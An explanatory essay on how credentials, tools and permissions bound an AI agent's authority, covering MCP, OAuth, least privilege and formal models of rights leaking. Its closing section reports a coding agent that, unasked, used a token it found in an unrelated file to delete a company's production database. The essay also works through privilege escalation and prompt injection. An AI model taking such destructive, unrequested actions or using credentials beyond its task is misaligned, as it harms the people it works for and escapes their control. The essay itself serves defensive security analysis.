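# How credentials, sensors and actuators set the limits of an AI agent's delegated authority

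## What an agent receives when it is given access

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents use a large language model to choose the actions. A language model produces only text, so before it can send an email or move a robot arm, somebody has to connect it to the mail account or the arm. These connections are the agent's access. A more capable model will find more uses for a given connection, including some that nobody had in mind, but it cannot act on anything its connections don't reach.

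An agent's access consists of credentials, sensors and actuators. A credential is a secret, such as a password or digital token, that proves to a system that its holder may perform certain operations. A sensor is anything the agent uses to read the state of the world. The word comes from robotics, but it covers database queries as well as cameras. An actuator is anything the agent uses to change the world, such as a motor or a delete command.

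People usually connect an agent to their accounts for a particular job, which usually needs much less access than the connections allow. The agent's delegated authority is the part of the user's own authority that the user meant to hand over. What the agent can do in practice depends instead on how the software around the model works.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out step by step:

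1. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the program offers to run, such as listing the files in a folder, and the list gives each tool's name and the form its inputs must take.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a block of structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The program reads the block, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.
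4. The model receives the conversation again, now with the result in it, and produces either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

A simple question about the files in a folder might take two or three rounds. For a larger job, such as reorganising part of a program and updating its tests, Anthropic describes dozens of tool calls in a row, with the model adjusting its approach after each result.

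The model can write a command, but another program has to run it. If the model writes a command to delete a file, for example, the file remains until that program acts. The program is often the developer's own application, but for a few tools, such as web search, it runs on the model provider's servers.

Sensors and actuators both belong to the third step. An operation that returns information is a sensor, and one with side effects is an actuator. Many tools are both. For example, a tool that runs commands on a computer can list a folder or empty it, depending on the command the model writes. Credentials are used at the same step, when the operation reaches a system that checks who is making the request. Reading often requires a credential, as writing does. For instance, an agent needs a valid token to read a private calendar.

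### Who holds the credential

The model's text passes through several programs before it has an effect in the world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for how agents find and call tools, names most of them. The model writes the call. The host, the application the user has open, manages the conversation, asks the user for consent and applies any policies it has. A tool server, a separate program, turns the call into a request to a particular service. The resource is the service or device that receives the request and holds the data or does the work.

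Under MCP's design, the full conversation stays with the host, and a tool server receives only the information it needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the server may receive a call to read a file without the request that led to it, so it cannot compare the call with the task.

The host or the tool server, in the middle of this chain, normally holds the credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with access rights, makes authorization optional. It recommends that a server running on the user's own machine take its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. For a server reached over the web, it recommends that the host go through an authorization procedure that lets it make requests on behalf of the resource's owner. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, offers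 its MCP server in both forms. GitHub's setup instructions (2026) put the token in an environment variable for the local version. For the remote version, the host can attach a token to its requests.

The model does not need to see the token in any of these arrangements. Keeping the token from the model makes it harder to steal but does little to limit what the agent can do. The tool server uses the token for every call it accepts, so the agent can still cause any operation that the server offers and the token permits. Anthropic recommends a stricter pattern, in which a proxy (a go-between program) outside the agent's environment adds the key to outgoing requests. The agent cannot leak the key, but it can still use it fully unless the proxy also restricts the requests.

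The credential's location matters more when the agent can run code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older layout in which the agent and the code it executes share a container (a closed-off environment on a computer) with the user's credentials. A one-line command may be enough to print the token, and the agent can then use it to send requests that none of its tools support. The newer layout runs the program that calls the model in a separate environment from the code the agent executes, so that code cannot reach the token.

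The resource that receives a request usually checks the credential but not the reasons for the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that four parties may be distinct: the one that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. The review also separates two checks that people often confuse: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether the requester may take that particular action. An agent with a valid token can pass authentication while doing something its user never delegated.

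### Principals, permissions, scopes and least privilege

In access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what, a principal is a person, organisation or program in whose name an action takes place and whose rights a system can check. When a coding assistant edits a file with its user's token, GitHub recognises the user as the principal. An organisation can also give an agent its own identity and rights, which makes the agent a principal too.

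A permission is a right to perform one operation directly on one resource, such as "read issues" on "repository A". Either the operation or the resource can be too broad.

The scope of a credential is the set of operations, resources and times for which it is valid. On GitHub the word has a narrower technical sense, a named bundle of operations that the user attaches to a token. GitHub, in *Scopes for OAuth apps*, makes clear that these bundles only ever restrict. A token's permissions are the overlap of two sets:

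permissions of the token = permissions of the user ∩ scope of the token

A token with the scope for administering an organisation gives no administrative rights unless its owner is also an owner of that organisation, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Two people can therefore select the same scope and create tokens with very different access. This is a concern when the token belongs to a senior engineer with access to everything, because it then reaches everything the scope covers.

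Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. Computer scientists formulated it in 1975 for computers that many people shared. They reasoned that a program with few rights does less damage when it goes wrong, and that when someone misuses a right, there are fewer programs to examine. But applying the principle requires someone to know what the task is and what access it needs.

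### A coding assistant with a GitHub token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an ordinary example that illustrates most of the questions about agent access. Programmers on GitHub keep each project in a repository and track its bugs and requests as "issues". A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository. The assistant reaches GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The user has given the assistant a "classic" personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, with the `repo` scope.

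The task needs two read-only tools in one repository, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access.

Suppose the user has access to 50 repositories, as in the simulation that Parkinson and colleagues run later in the paper. If each tool in each repository is counted separately, the task needs 2 combinations and the assistant has about 2,000, of which about 800 can change something. These figures are rough because not every tool acts on a single repository, but the assistant has roughly a thousand times as many combinations as the task needs.

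Users' carelessness explains only some of this. GitHub has no classic scope that only allows reading a private repository. The `repo` scope covers reading and writing code and managing collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages that a repository sends to other systems when something happens in it). GitHub names `repo` as the required scope for both the tool that lists issues and the tool that reads one. A user who wants an assistant to read a private project's issues with a classic token must therefore also give it permission to change the project.

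GitHub recommends its newer "fine-grained" tokens instead, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and to specific permissions such as reading issues. Such a token gives the assistant almost exactly the access it needs for the summary, though GitHub also includes read access to all public repositories in every fine-grained token. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it has to change code, which the token doesn't allow. The user can adjust permissions for each task, but that has its own drawbacks.

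### Intended, permitted and possible

The example contains three sets of actions that are easy to confuse.

| Set | What it contains | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | What the user meant to hand over | Reading the issues of one repository |
| Permissions | What the agent's credentials allow directly | Reading and writing in every repository the user can access |
| Authority | Everything the agent can cause, directly or indirectly | Whatever the server's tools can do with the token, plus the effects of any other credential, program or person the agent can reach |

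A set does not always contain the one above it. An agent's authority can be smaller than its permissions. For example, GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes the writing tools from its tool list, but the token the server uses still permits writing. An agent confined to that server in this mode can do less than its credential permits. If the agent can also run commands on the machine where the token is stored, the read-only mode no longer limits it, because any program with the token can contact GitHub directly.

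The list of tools can also overstate an assistant's permissions. Since January 2026 the server has hidden the tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, however, the server shows all tools, and GitHub's API refuses the forbidden calls (GitHub, 2026). An assistant with a very narrow token may therefore see a long list of tools, most of which fail when it tries them.

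An agent's authority can also exceed its permissions, because it may find more credentials or trigger other programs that have their own rights. Parkinson and colleagues partly account for this by defining "effective authority" as the set of operation–resource pairs that an agent can cause at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. They concede that this is hard to measure. A component that issues credentials can add up what it has issued, but security depends on everything the agent can cause.

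Permissions are easier to establish than authority or delegated authority. GitHub, for example, lists a classic token's scopes in its response to a single request. Working out an agent's authority requires investigating the whole system. Delegated authority exists only in the user's head, and often the only evidence of it is one sentence typed into a chat window. Applying least privilege means limiting permissions to what that sentence requires, in the hope of reducing authority too.

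### Why agents strain older access control

Most access control in use today was developed for people with stable jobs and programs with fixed functions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An Android app's developer selects permissions from a list that the operating system provides, and the user sees them at installation. An analyst can inspect the app's code to check whether it needs them. This all works because the app does a fixed set of things.

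An agent decides its steps one at a time, each depending on the result of the last, so neither the developer nor the user can list them beforehand or inspect them in code. Some of those results contain text written by outsiders, and an agent may follow that text as if it were an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. But a blanket rule against acting on what it reads would make the agent far less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. Many users would welcome this, though the agent has widened its own task because of something it read.

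Instructions in ordinary language also make it hard to set an agent's permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service similar to GitHub). The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the instruction. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change. The software then has to derive a new policy while the agent's working text contains material from the issue page, which an outsider may have written. Erasing that text and starting again is safer, but the agent loses everything it had learned.

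The instruction "Summarise the open issues" is unusually precise, but two sensible users could still disagree about whether it allows the assistant to follow a link into another repository.

People are also unpredictable and take instructions in ordinary language, and organisations have long given them more access than they need, but part of what restrains people lies outside the computer. Parkinson and colleagues discuss earlier schemes that gave employees a budget for risky access and counted on them to use it carefully, because running out made an audit more likely. An agent, they observe, has no fear of audit, so its limits must hold without relying on deterrence. A general-purpose assistant also lacks anything like a job description from which an administrator could derive its permissions. It may summarise issues in the morning and repair a build in the afternoon, so a fixed set of permissions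 that covers both tasks gives it more access than either one requires.

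## Working out what an agent can affect

Computer scientists studied how to work out an ordinary program's authority decades before language models existed, and most of their findings apply unchanged to agents.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file that lists a computer's user accounts, but Bob does not. Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob a copy, Bob gets the contents without breaking any rule, and so has authority to read the file without having permission.

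Bob's authority depends partly on Alice's two permissions and partly on her behaviour. If Alice stops forwarding the text, Bob loses the authority even though no permissions have changed. An administrator who lists everyone with permission to read the file will find Alice but not Bob.

In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) gives an example closer to an agent's tool calls. A user has permission to invoke a service. If the service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update. Most of an agent's tools work this way, since the tool server makes the actual request.

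Permissions also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. At GitHub's boundary, the tool server has permission to write in a repository, while at the tool server's boundary, the assistant has permission to call a certain tool. The assistant can cause the same changes under either description, which is why Miller and Shapiro care about authority. They add that nobody has settled whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority. The difference is large. An agent's only permission may be to send messages to another program, but if that program has an administrator's rights and carries out every request, the agent has nearly unlimited authority.

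### Bounds on authority

In general, nobody can predict a program's exact authority, because it depends on what all the other programs will do. Miller and Shapiro therefore look for bounds on that authority, which either reliably rule out an effect or leave it possible.

One bound uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that any program may do anything its permissions allow. Under this bound, Bob may be able to read a file if Alice can both read it and send messages to him. If no chain of permissions connects the file to Bob, he cannot read it, whatever the programs do.

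The bound is tighter if it takes into account the known behaviour of some programs as well as their permissions. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the "caretaker", a design from 1974. Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a third program, Carol, so she gives him access to a caretaker, a few lines of code that forward Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches the forwarding off. The caretaker's permissions would let it give Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice could never take back, but anyone who reads its code can see that it won't.

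A proxy that adds a key to an agent's requests can work in a similar way. Suppose the key allows both reading and writing, but the proxy forwards only read requests. Based on the permissions alone, the agent might be able to write. The proxy's code prevents this, provided that the code is correct and the agent has no other way to use the key.

Miller and Shapiro recommend the arrangement-only bound for potential adversaries and the tighter bound for programs whose behaviour there is reason to trust. A language-model agent should be treated as a potential adversary even if it usually behaves well, because a prompt injection may redirect it. The small, fixed programs around it are better candidates for the tighter bound.

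Later researchers made these ideas more precise. Spiessens's *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007) models how programs restrict the spread of authority among the programs they interact with. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, proposes formal definitions that distinguish what a program can do now from what it could eventually do.

### Sensors and actuators at the boundary

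The same analysis covers physical equipment. Miller and Shapiro divide the world into a computational system, which contains every program and file of interest, and everything outside it, with devices on the boundary. A program can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an actuator, or output device, that it can reach. The outside world can affect a program only through a sensor, or input device, that can send messages to that program. Miller and Shapiro do not explain what happens beyond the device.

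To find out whether an agent can move a warehouse robot, one looks for a chain of permissions from the agent to the robot's motor controller, just as one would look for a chain that ends in a delete command.

Inside the system, a program can pass on only the access it already has, and only to programs it can already reach. Miller and Shapiro call this "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of programs that start unconnected will stay unconnected, because no program can reach both groups and connect them. An agent with no path to the motor controller can never gain one by following the rules, however capable its model is.

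This guarantee is weaker for most current agents. Miller and Shapiro assume that access consists of references that a program cannot forge, and that ordinary data carries information but no access. But agents usually reach services with tokens, which are text. An agent that reads a token can often use it, so any file the agent can read may give it access to another service. An agent can also affect a machine it has no software link to if it displays an instruction on a screen and a technician types it in.

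### The access matrix and the safety question

Permissions can change, for instance when an agent edits a sharing list or adds an account to a group. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, worked out how far one can predict the results of such changes.

An access matrix is a table of a system's permissions, with a row for each program or user and a column for each thing they can have rights over. In one example, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives a program called Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

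| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The full matrix also has columns for Sam and Joe, since one program can have rights over another, but those columns are empty in this example.

The matrix changes only through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, performs a list of basic operations. An operation can enter or delete a right in a cell, or create or destroy a program or a resource. To share Data, Sam runs a command that checks whether Sam owns the file and, if so, enters "read" in Joe's cell.

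Harrison and colleagues then pose the safety question of whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right in a cell that lacked it. They wanted users to be able to tell, before giving away a right, whether it could leak further to people who should not have it. For an agent, the most useful version of the question specifies both the program and the resource, as in "can this agent ever get write access to this database?"

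No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues build the imitation as follows:

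- Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the matrix. Each program owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the program at the machine's current position.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for these rights, deletes them and enters new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command also creates a new program.

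The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

Harrison and colleagues' formal definition concerns a leak into any cell. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions of the question and show that the version about a particular program and resource is also undecidable in general. They also found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, leaving its main results intact.

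### Systems that do have an answer

Harrison and colleagues showed in 1976 that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right will leak, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. They compared the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but one can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is unambiguous. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 result to mean that nobody can ever calculate whether a right will leak, a reading that Harrison and colleagues had warned against.

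Whether an algorithm can always work out what an agent can affect depends on the rules by which rights can change. Some fixed sets of commands are so flexible that no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix, while others have a method that is always correct but may be slow.

| Rules for changing rights | Does an algorithm exist? | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any commands | No | – |
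| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes | Probably exponential, if the algorithm must handle any set of such commands |
| No command creates anything | Yes | Probably exponential |
| Graham–Denning rules | Yes | Grows with the cube of the system's size |
| Take-grant rules | Yes | Grows in proportion to the system's size |

The take-grant model dates from the same year as the undecidability result, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on the period. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its rules. The model represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Programs can change the graph in four ways:

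- **Take:** if A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- **Grant:** if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- **Create:** a program can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up rights that it has.

If two programs cooperate, rights can also move against the direction of an arrow. Suppose B can take rights from A, and A needs a right that B has. A creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it. B takes the grant right over the object from A and uses it to give the object the right A needs. A then takes that right from the object. Each program in a group joined by take or grant arrows can therefore obtain any right that another program in the group has.

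Checking whether a program can obtain a right then means finding a suitable path through the graph, which remains quick even though programs can create new objects without limit. Bishop adds rules for information that moves without any right changing hands. If A can read from B and B can read from C, information can flow from C to A. These rules cover cases like Alice and Bob, which a search for transferred rights would miss.

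The Graham–Denning rules come from an early scheme in which owners decide who gets access to their resources. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm for deciding safety in this scheme and call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access.

They also correct a mistake that matters for agents. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted programs from the matrix before testing for leaks, so that the test does not count leaks that only a trusted program would cause. But a program that never starts a change itself may still act as a go-between for others. For example, a deployment service might do nothing until another program calls it. If an analyst deletes the service because it is trusted, the analysis also misses every path through it.

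### Expanding an agent's permissions step by step

For an agent in an ordinary company, an analyst can start with the agent's permissions and keep adding whatever they let it reach. Most of these additions are credentials the agent can read, programs it can instruct or rights it can change.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of this procedure. Each rule has a set of conditions and a result, and all the conditions must hold together. A token for a service and a network connection to it, for example, jointly give access to the service, while either alone gives nothing. If C₀ is the set of permissions at the start, each round produces a larger set:

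Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {results of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ}

The expansion ends when a round adds nothing new. It must end, because the possible additions are finite and nothing leaves the set.

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to fix the layout of its website. The assistant can read the files in the project folder and send requests over the company's internal network. It has no permission to change the production system (the live website and its database). One configuration file in the folder contains a token for the build server, the machine that tests new code and packages it for release.

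| Round | What the assistant gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reading the project's files; using the internal network | The company gave it these permissions |
| 1 | The build server's token | The token is in a configuration file that the assistant can read |
| 2 | Running its own commands on the build server | The server accepts jobs from anyone who has the token and can connect to it |
| 3 | Putting the build server's account in the "release" group | That account may edit the group's list of members |
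| 4 | Writing to the production system | Members of the release group may write to it |
| 5 | Nothing | The expansion stops |

The assistant's read access to one file has become write access to production. A reviewer who looked only at its two permissions might well have approved both. In a similar case in 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found in a file to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS.

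The table also helps the company decide what to fix. Removing the token from the file would prevent the expansion. If the company cut the assistant's connection to the build server, the assistant could still read the token but could not use it. The company could also stop the build server's account from editing the release group. The assistant could then still run commands on the build server, but this change would protect production from anyone else who obtained the token.

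The calculation takes little computing time. Spera's algorithm keeps a count of the unmet conditions for each rule, lowers the count whenever one of them enters the set, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* possible additions and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, the computing time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. Spera found rules with several conditions in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks drawn from two public collections.

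The undecidability result does not apply to this method because the analyst fixes the list of possible additions beforehand. If an agent can create accounts or start other agents without limit, that list would be endless. The analyst can instead use a single entry for all the accounts the agent might create, and give that entry every right that any of them could have. The expansion then finishes, but it may report access that the agent could not actually gain.

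Security engineers often speak of a program's "blast radius". *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in language-model agents, cites a definition of the term as all the resources a program can access in a permission graph.

### When several agents are combined

Suppose the company divides the assistant's two permissions between two agents, so that one can only read the project's files and the other can only use the internal network. An analyst who works out what each agent can reach separately finds that the first can get the token and the second gains nothing. If the agents can exchange messages, however, the first can send the token to the second, which can use it to reach the production system.

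Spera proves that two agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. The proof needs only three items: one that the first agent has, one that the second has, and a forbidden result that requires both. This can happen only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had a single condition, the two agents together could reach only what one or the other could already reach. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known of the effect, but it matters in practice for companies that approve agents one at a time, because those approvals do not establish that the agents are safe together.

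*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to examine all of a company's agents at once. The analyst draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. Two agents that can communicate directly get arrows in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task may receive a prompt injection in the answer. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

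To keep the graph manageable, Parisel retains only arrows between agents whose actions reach across distant parts of the company. The distance between two actions is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. The whole company has depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has depth 1. A sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering are therefore 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. Legal lies outside Operations, so the distance from Finance to Legal is 1.75 × 1/2 ≈ 0.88. The example draws an arrow at distances of about 0.22 or more, and allows no single agent to cover a distance greater than 0.5.

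In the example, one of the agents requests releases and another decides whether to approve them. The requesting agent can write to a queue of review evidence and can read a release once it has approval. The deciding agent reads the evidence and writes the decision. The requesting agent's actions are at most about 0.05 apart and the deciding agent's at most about 0.22, so both agents are well within the limit. The requesting agent stays within the limit even when Parisel adds the deciding agent's actions to its own, yet it can write the evidence on which its own approval depends.

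Parisel's test for "collusion" flags this pair because one agent can influence another that controls its access. It also flags an agent that can influence another whose access it approves, and connected agents that together reach two areas the company wants to keep separate. The agents don't have to intend to cooperate, since a manipulated document in the evidence queue could have the same effect.

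Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested combinations of agents' contributions that were each acceptable alone but together enabled a prohibited use. Without a check on the combined result, the system let through 86.0% of the outcomes it should have denied. With the check, it let through none of them and still delivered everything it was authorized to deliver.

### What static analysis overstates and misses

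These static calculations examine how a system is arranged without running it, so they are prone to false alarms. In the website example, the build server might require a person to approve each job, or the token might have expired. The expansion never removes anything from the set, so it also combines permissions that the agent never has at the same time. Parisel's model likewise leaves out time, conditional approvals and delays in revoking access.

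Chains of influence can be misleading too. Suppose one agent writes a report that a second agent reads, and the second writes to a calendar that a third reads. If these arrows pass the distance threshold, Parisel counts a path from the first agent to the third, even if nothing in the report ever affects the calendar. In a company where all agents share a messaging system, an analyst may find that nearly every agent can reach every other. That is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't much help the analyst decide which connection to remove.

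Static analysis can also understate the danger. Parisel's distance depends on where a resource sits in the company and how sensitive it is, so the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero. The sensitivity labels cover secrecy and unauthorized changes, but not availability or physical safety. An engineer analysing an agent that controls machinery would have to add both.

Some limits concern an agent's reasons for acting, which a list of permissions does not contain. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different times because one appointment is a confidential interview, its choice can reveal something about the interview. Its permissions still allow every step: reading the calendar, picking free slots and sending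 a proposal.

The analysis also covers only the routes that someone has put into it. Miller and Shapiro deliberately exclude covert channels, in which programs signal to each other through side effects such as how long a task takes. A flaw in the build server's software might let the assistant in without a token, and no rule in the table would show it. An analyst who did not know that the configuration file contained a token would find nothing to add in round 1, and would wrongly conclude that the assistant could not touch production.

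## Credentials that grant more than the task needs

The build server in the website example accepted its token from anyone who sent it, and most tokens that agents use work the same way. Many also permit far more than their intended task requires.

### How a bearer token works

A bearer token is a string of characters that gives certain rights to whoever presents it. It usually comes from an authorization server, a program that checks who the user is and what the user has approved. With a personal access token like the one in the GitHub example, the user creates the token on a settings page and pastes it wherever a program needs it.

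Some tokens are random strings, and the service that receives one looks up its rights in a database. Others carry the information themselves, in a block of data with a digital signature. A signed token for an assistant that reads a user's files might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | login.example.com | The authorization server that issued the token |
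| Subject | User 4821 | The user whose rights the token carries |
| Client | Desk Assistant | The application that obtained the token |
| Audience | files.example.com | The service that should accept the token |
| Scope | `files:read` | The operations the token covers |
| Expiry | 15:00 today | When the token stops working |

The application attaches the token to every request, in a line that begins with the word "Bearer". The resource then makes several checks:

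1. It verifies the signature, or finds the random string in its database.
2. It checks that the token has not expired and, if it can, that nobody has revoked it. A resource that relies on the signature alone may go on accepting a revoked token until it expires.
3. It checks that the audience is its own address.
4. It checks that the scope covers the operation and that the user has the right to perform it.

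None of these checks identifies the program that sent the request. A person, a nightly script and an agent that found the token in a file can all send the same characters. The client field records which application obtained the token, not which program is using it now.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is a standard procedure by which a user can give an application a limited token without revealing a password. Model Context Protocol bases its current authorization rules, dated 28 July 2026, on OAuth. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read some files through a remote tool server that follows these rules:

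1. The host application sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server. The reply should also name the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The host identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where its developer has published a description of the application.
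3. The host opens the user's browser at the authorization server and asks for certain scopes on this particular tool server. It also sends a scrambled version of a secret it has just generated.
4. The user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code.
5. The host exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. An attacker who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret. The host may also get a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens later.
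6. The host attaches the access token to its requests. The tool server must reject tokens issued for any other service.

If the assistant later tries to write a file, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The host should then request a new token that covers both reading and writing, a procedure called step-up authorization.

This is much better than pasting a personal token into a settings file, because the user can see what access the application requests and the token works with only one tool server. But a scope such as `files:write` describes a kind of operation without specifying which file the user meant, so a server that checks only the scope will accept a write to the wrong file.

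The procedure can also produce a very broad token if the server's developer is careless. When a server doesn't specify the scope a request needs, the host requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose host usually has too little information about the service to choose, so the user and the authorization server should decide. The same document warns developers against publishing every possible scope on that list. If they do, the user may see a long list of technical names and a single button to approve them all.

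The user's approval may also cover only part of the access a task uses. A tool server for a service such as Slack or GitHub often needs a second token to contact that service. MCP's rules forbid it to forward the user's MCP token, partly because forwarding could make the service's logs attribute requests to the wrong source. The scopes on the MCP token do not restrict the second token, which may be much broader. If the second token allows writes, only the tool server's own code prevents a read-only user from causing one.

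### Servers that skip the procedure

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an internet search that found 7,973 live MCP servers, each confirmed by sending it an opening message. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system that let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

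The protocol's history may explain some of this, because developers who wrote servers early had little guidance. Its first version, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. The protocol added OAuth in March 2025 and a requirement to check a token's audience that June.

Zhou and colleagues could test only 119 OAuth servers end to end, and they found at least one flaw in each. The result may not hold for OAuth servers generally, because all 119 allowed applications to register automatically and the team excluded many servers behind corporate access controls.

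*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports worse results from a smaller sample, with no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 servers tested. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. Some servers required a token but accepted an empty or easily guessed one.

These figures describe whether a server checks its callers, not how much it then lets them do. The two problems compound each other, because a server that doesn't check its callers gives all of them whatever access its own credentials allow.

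### The user's identity or the agent's own

An agent can use its user's token or an account of its own that an organisation gives it. OAuth is a middle option, because the user's token also identifies the application that obtained it.

| | User's personal token | OAuth grant to the application | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the resource's log | The user | The user and the application | The agent; the user only if the agent's software passes on the name |
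| What revocation stops | Everything that uses the token | The application's access for that user | The agent's work for everyone |
| Upper limit on access | The user's rights within the token's scope | The user's rights within the approved scopes | The rights an administrator gave the agent |

A personal token is the easiest credential to set up, but it makes an agent's actions the hardest to investigate afterwards. If an agent uses it to delete a file, the log shows that the user deleted the file. Revoking the token may also break the user's scripts and every other agent that depends on it, so people may hesitate when they should act quickly.

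Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, recommended in July 2026 that organisations give each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. It warned that teams often do not decide whether an agent acts as itself, as its user or as some mixture of the two. After an incident, the logs may then show the tool call but not who authorised it or under what role. Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, its role and scope, the resource, and the user on whose behalf it acted, with an identifier that links the records from each system involved.

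Sharing one account among several agents removes most of these benefits. Investigators can't tell which agent acted, and an administrator who shuts down one agent has to change the secret for all of them.

An agent with its own account can still have broad access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant it another broad role that allows writing, without redesigning the first. An agent may also have rights that some of its users lack. If a company's assistant can read every personnel file, a junior employee may be able to learn a colleague's salary by asking it, unless the assistant's software also checks the employee's rights.

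### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a software hosting company.

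The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database.

To do so, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send commands to the service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, but it was valid for the whole account. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's API required no confirmation and deleted the volume, which contained the production data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

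When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the instructions it had broken, including a rule against running destructive commands the user had not requested. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, the instructions did not limit what the token permitted.

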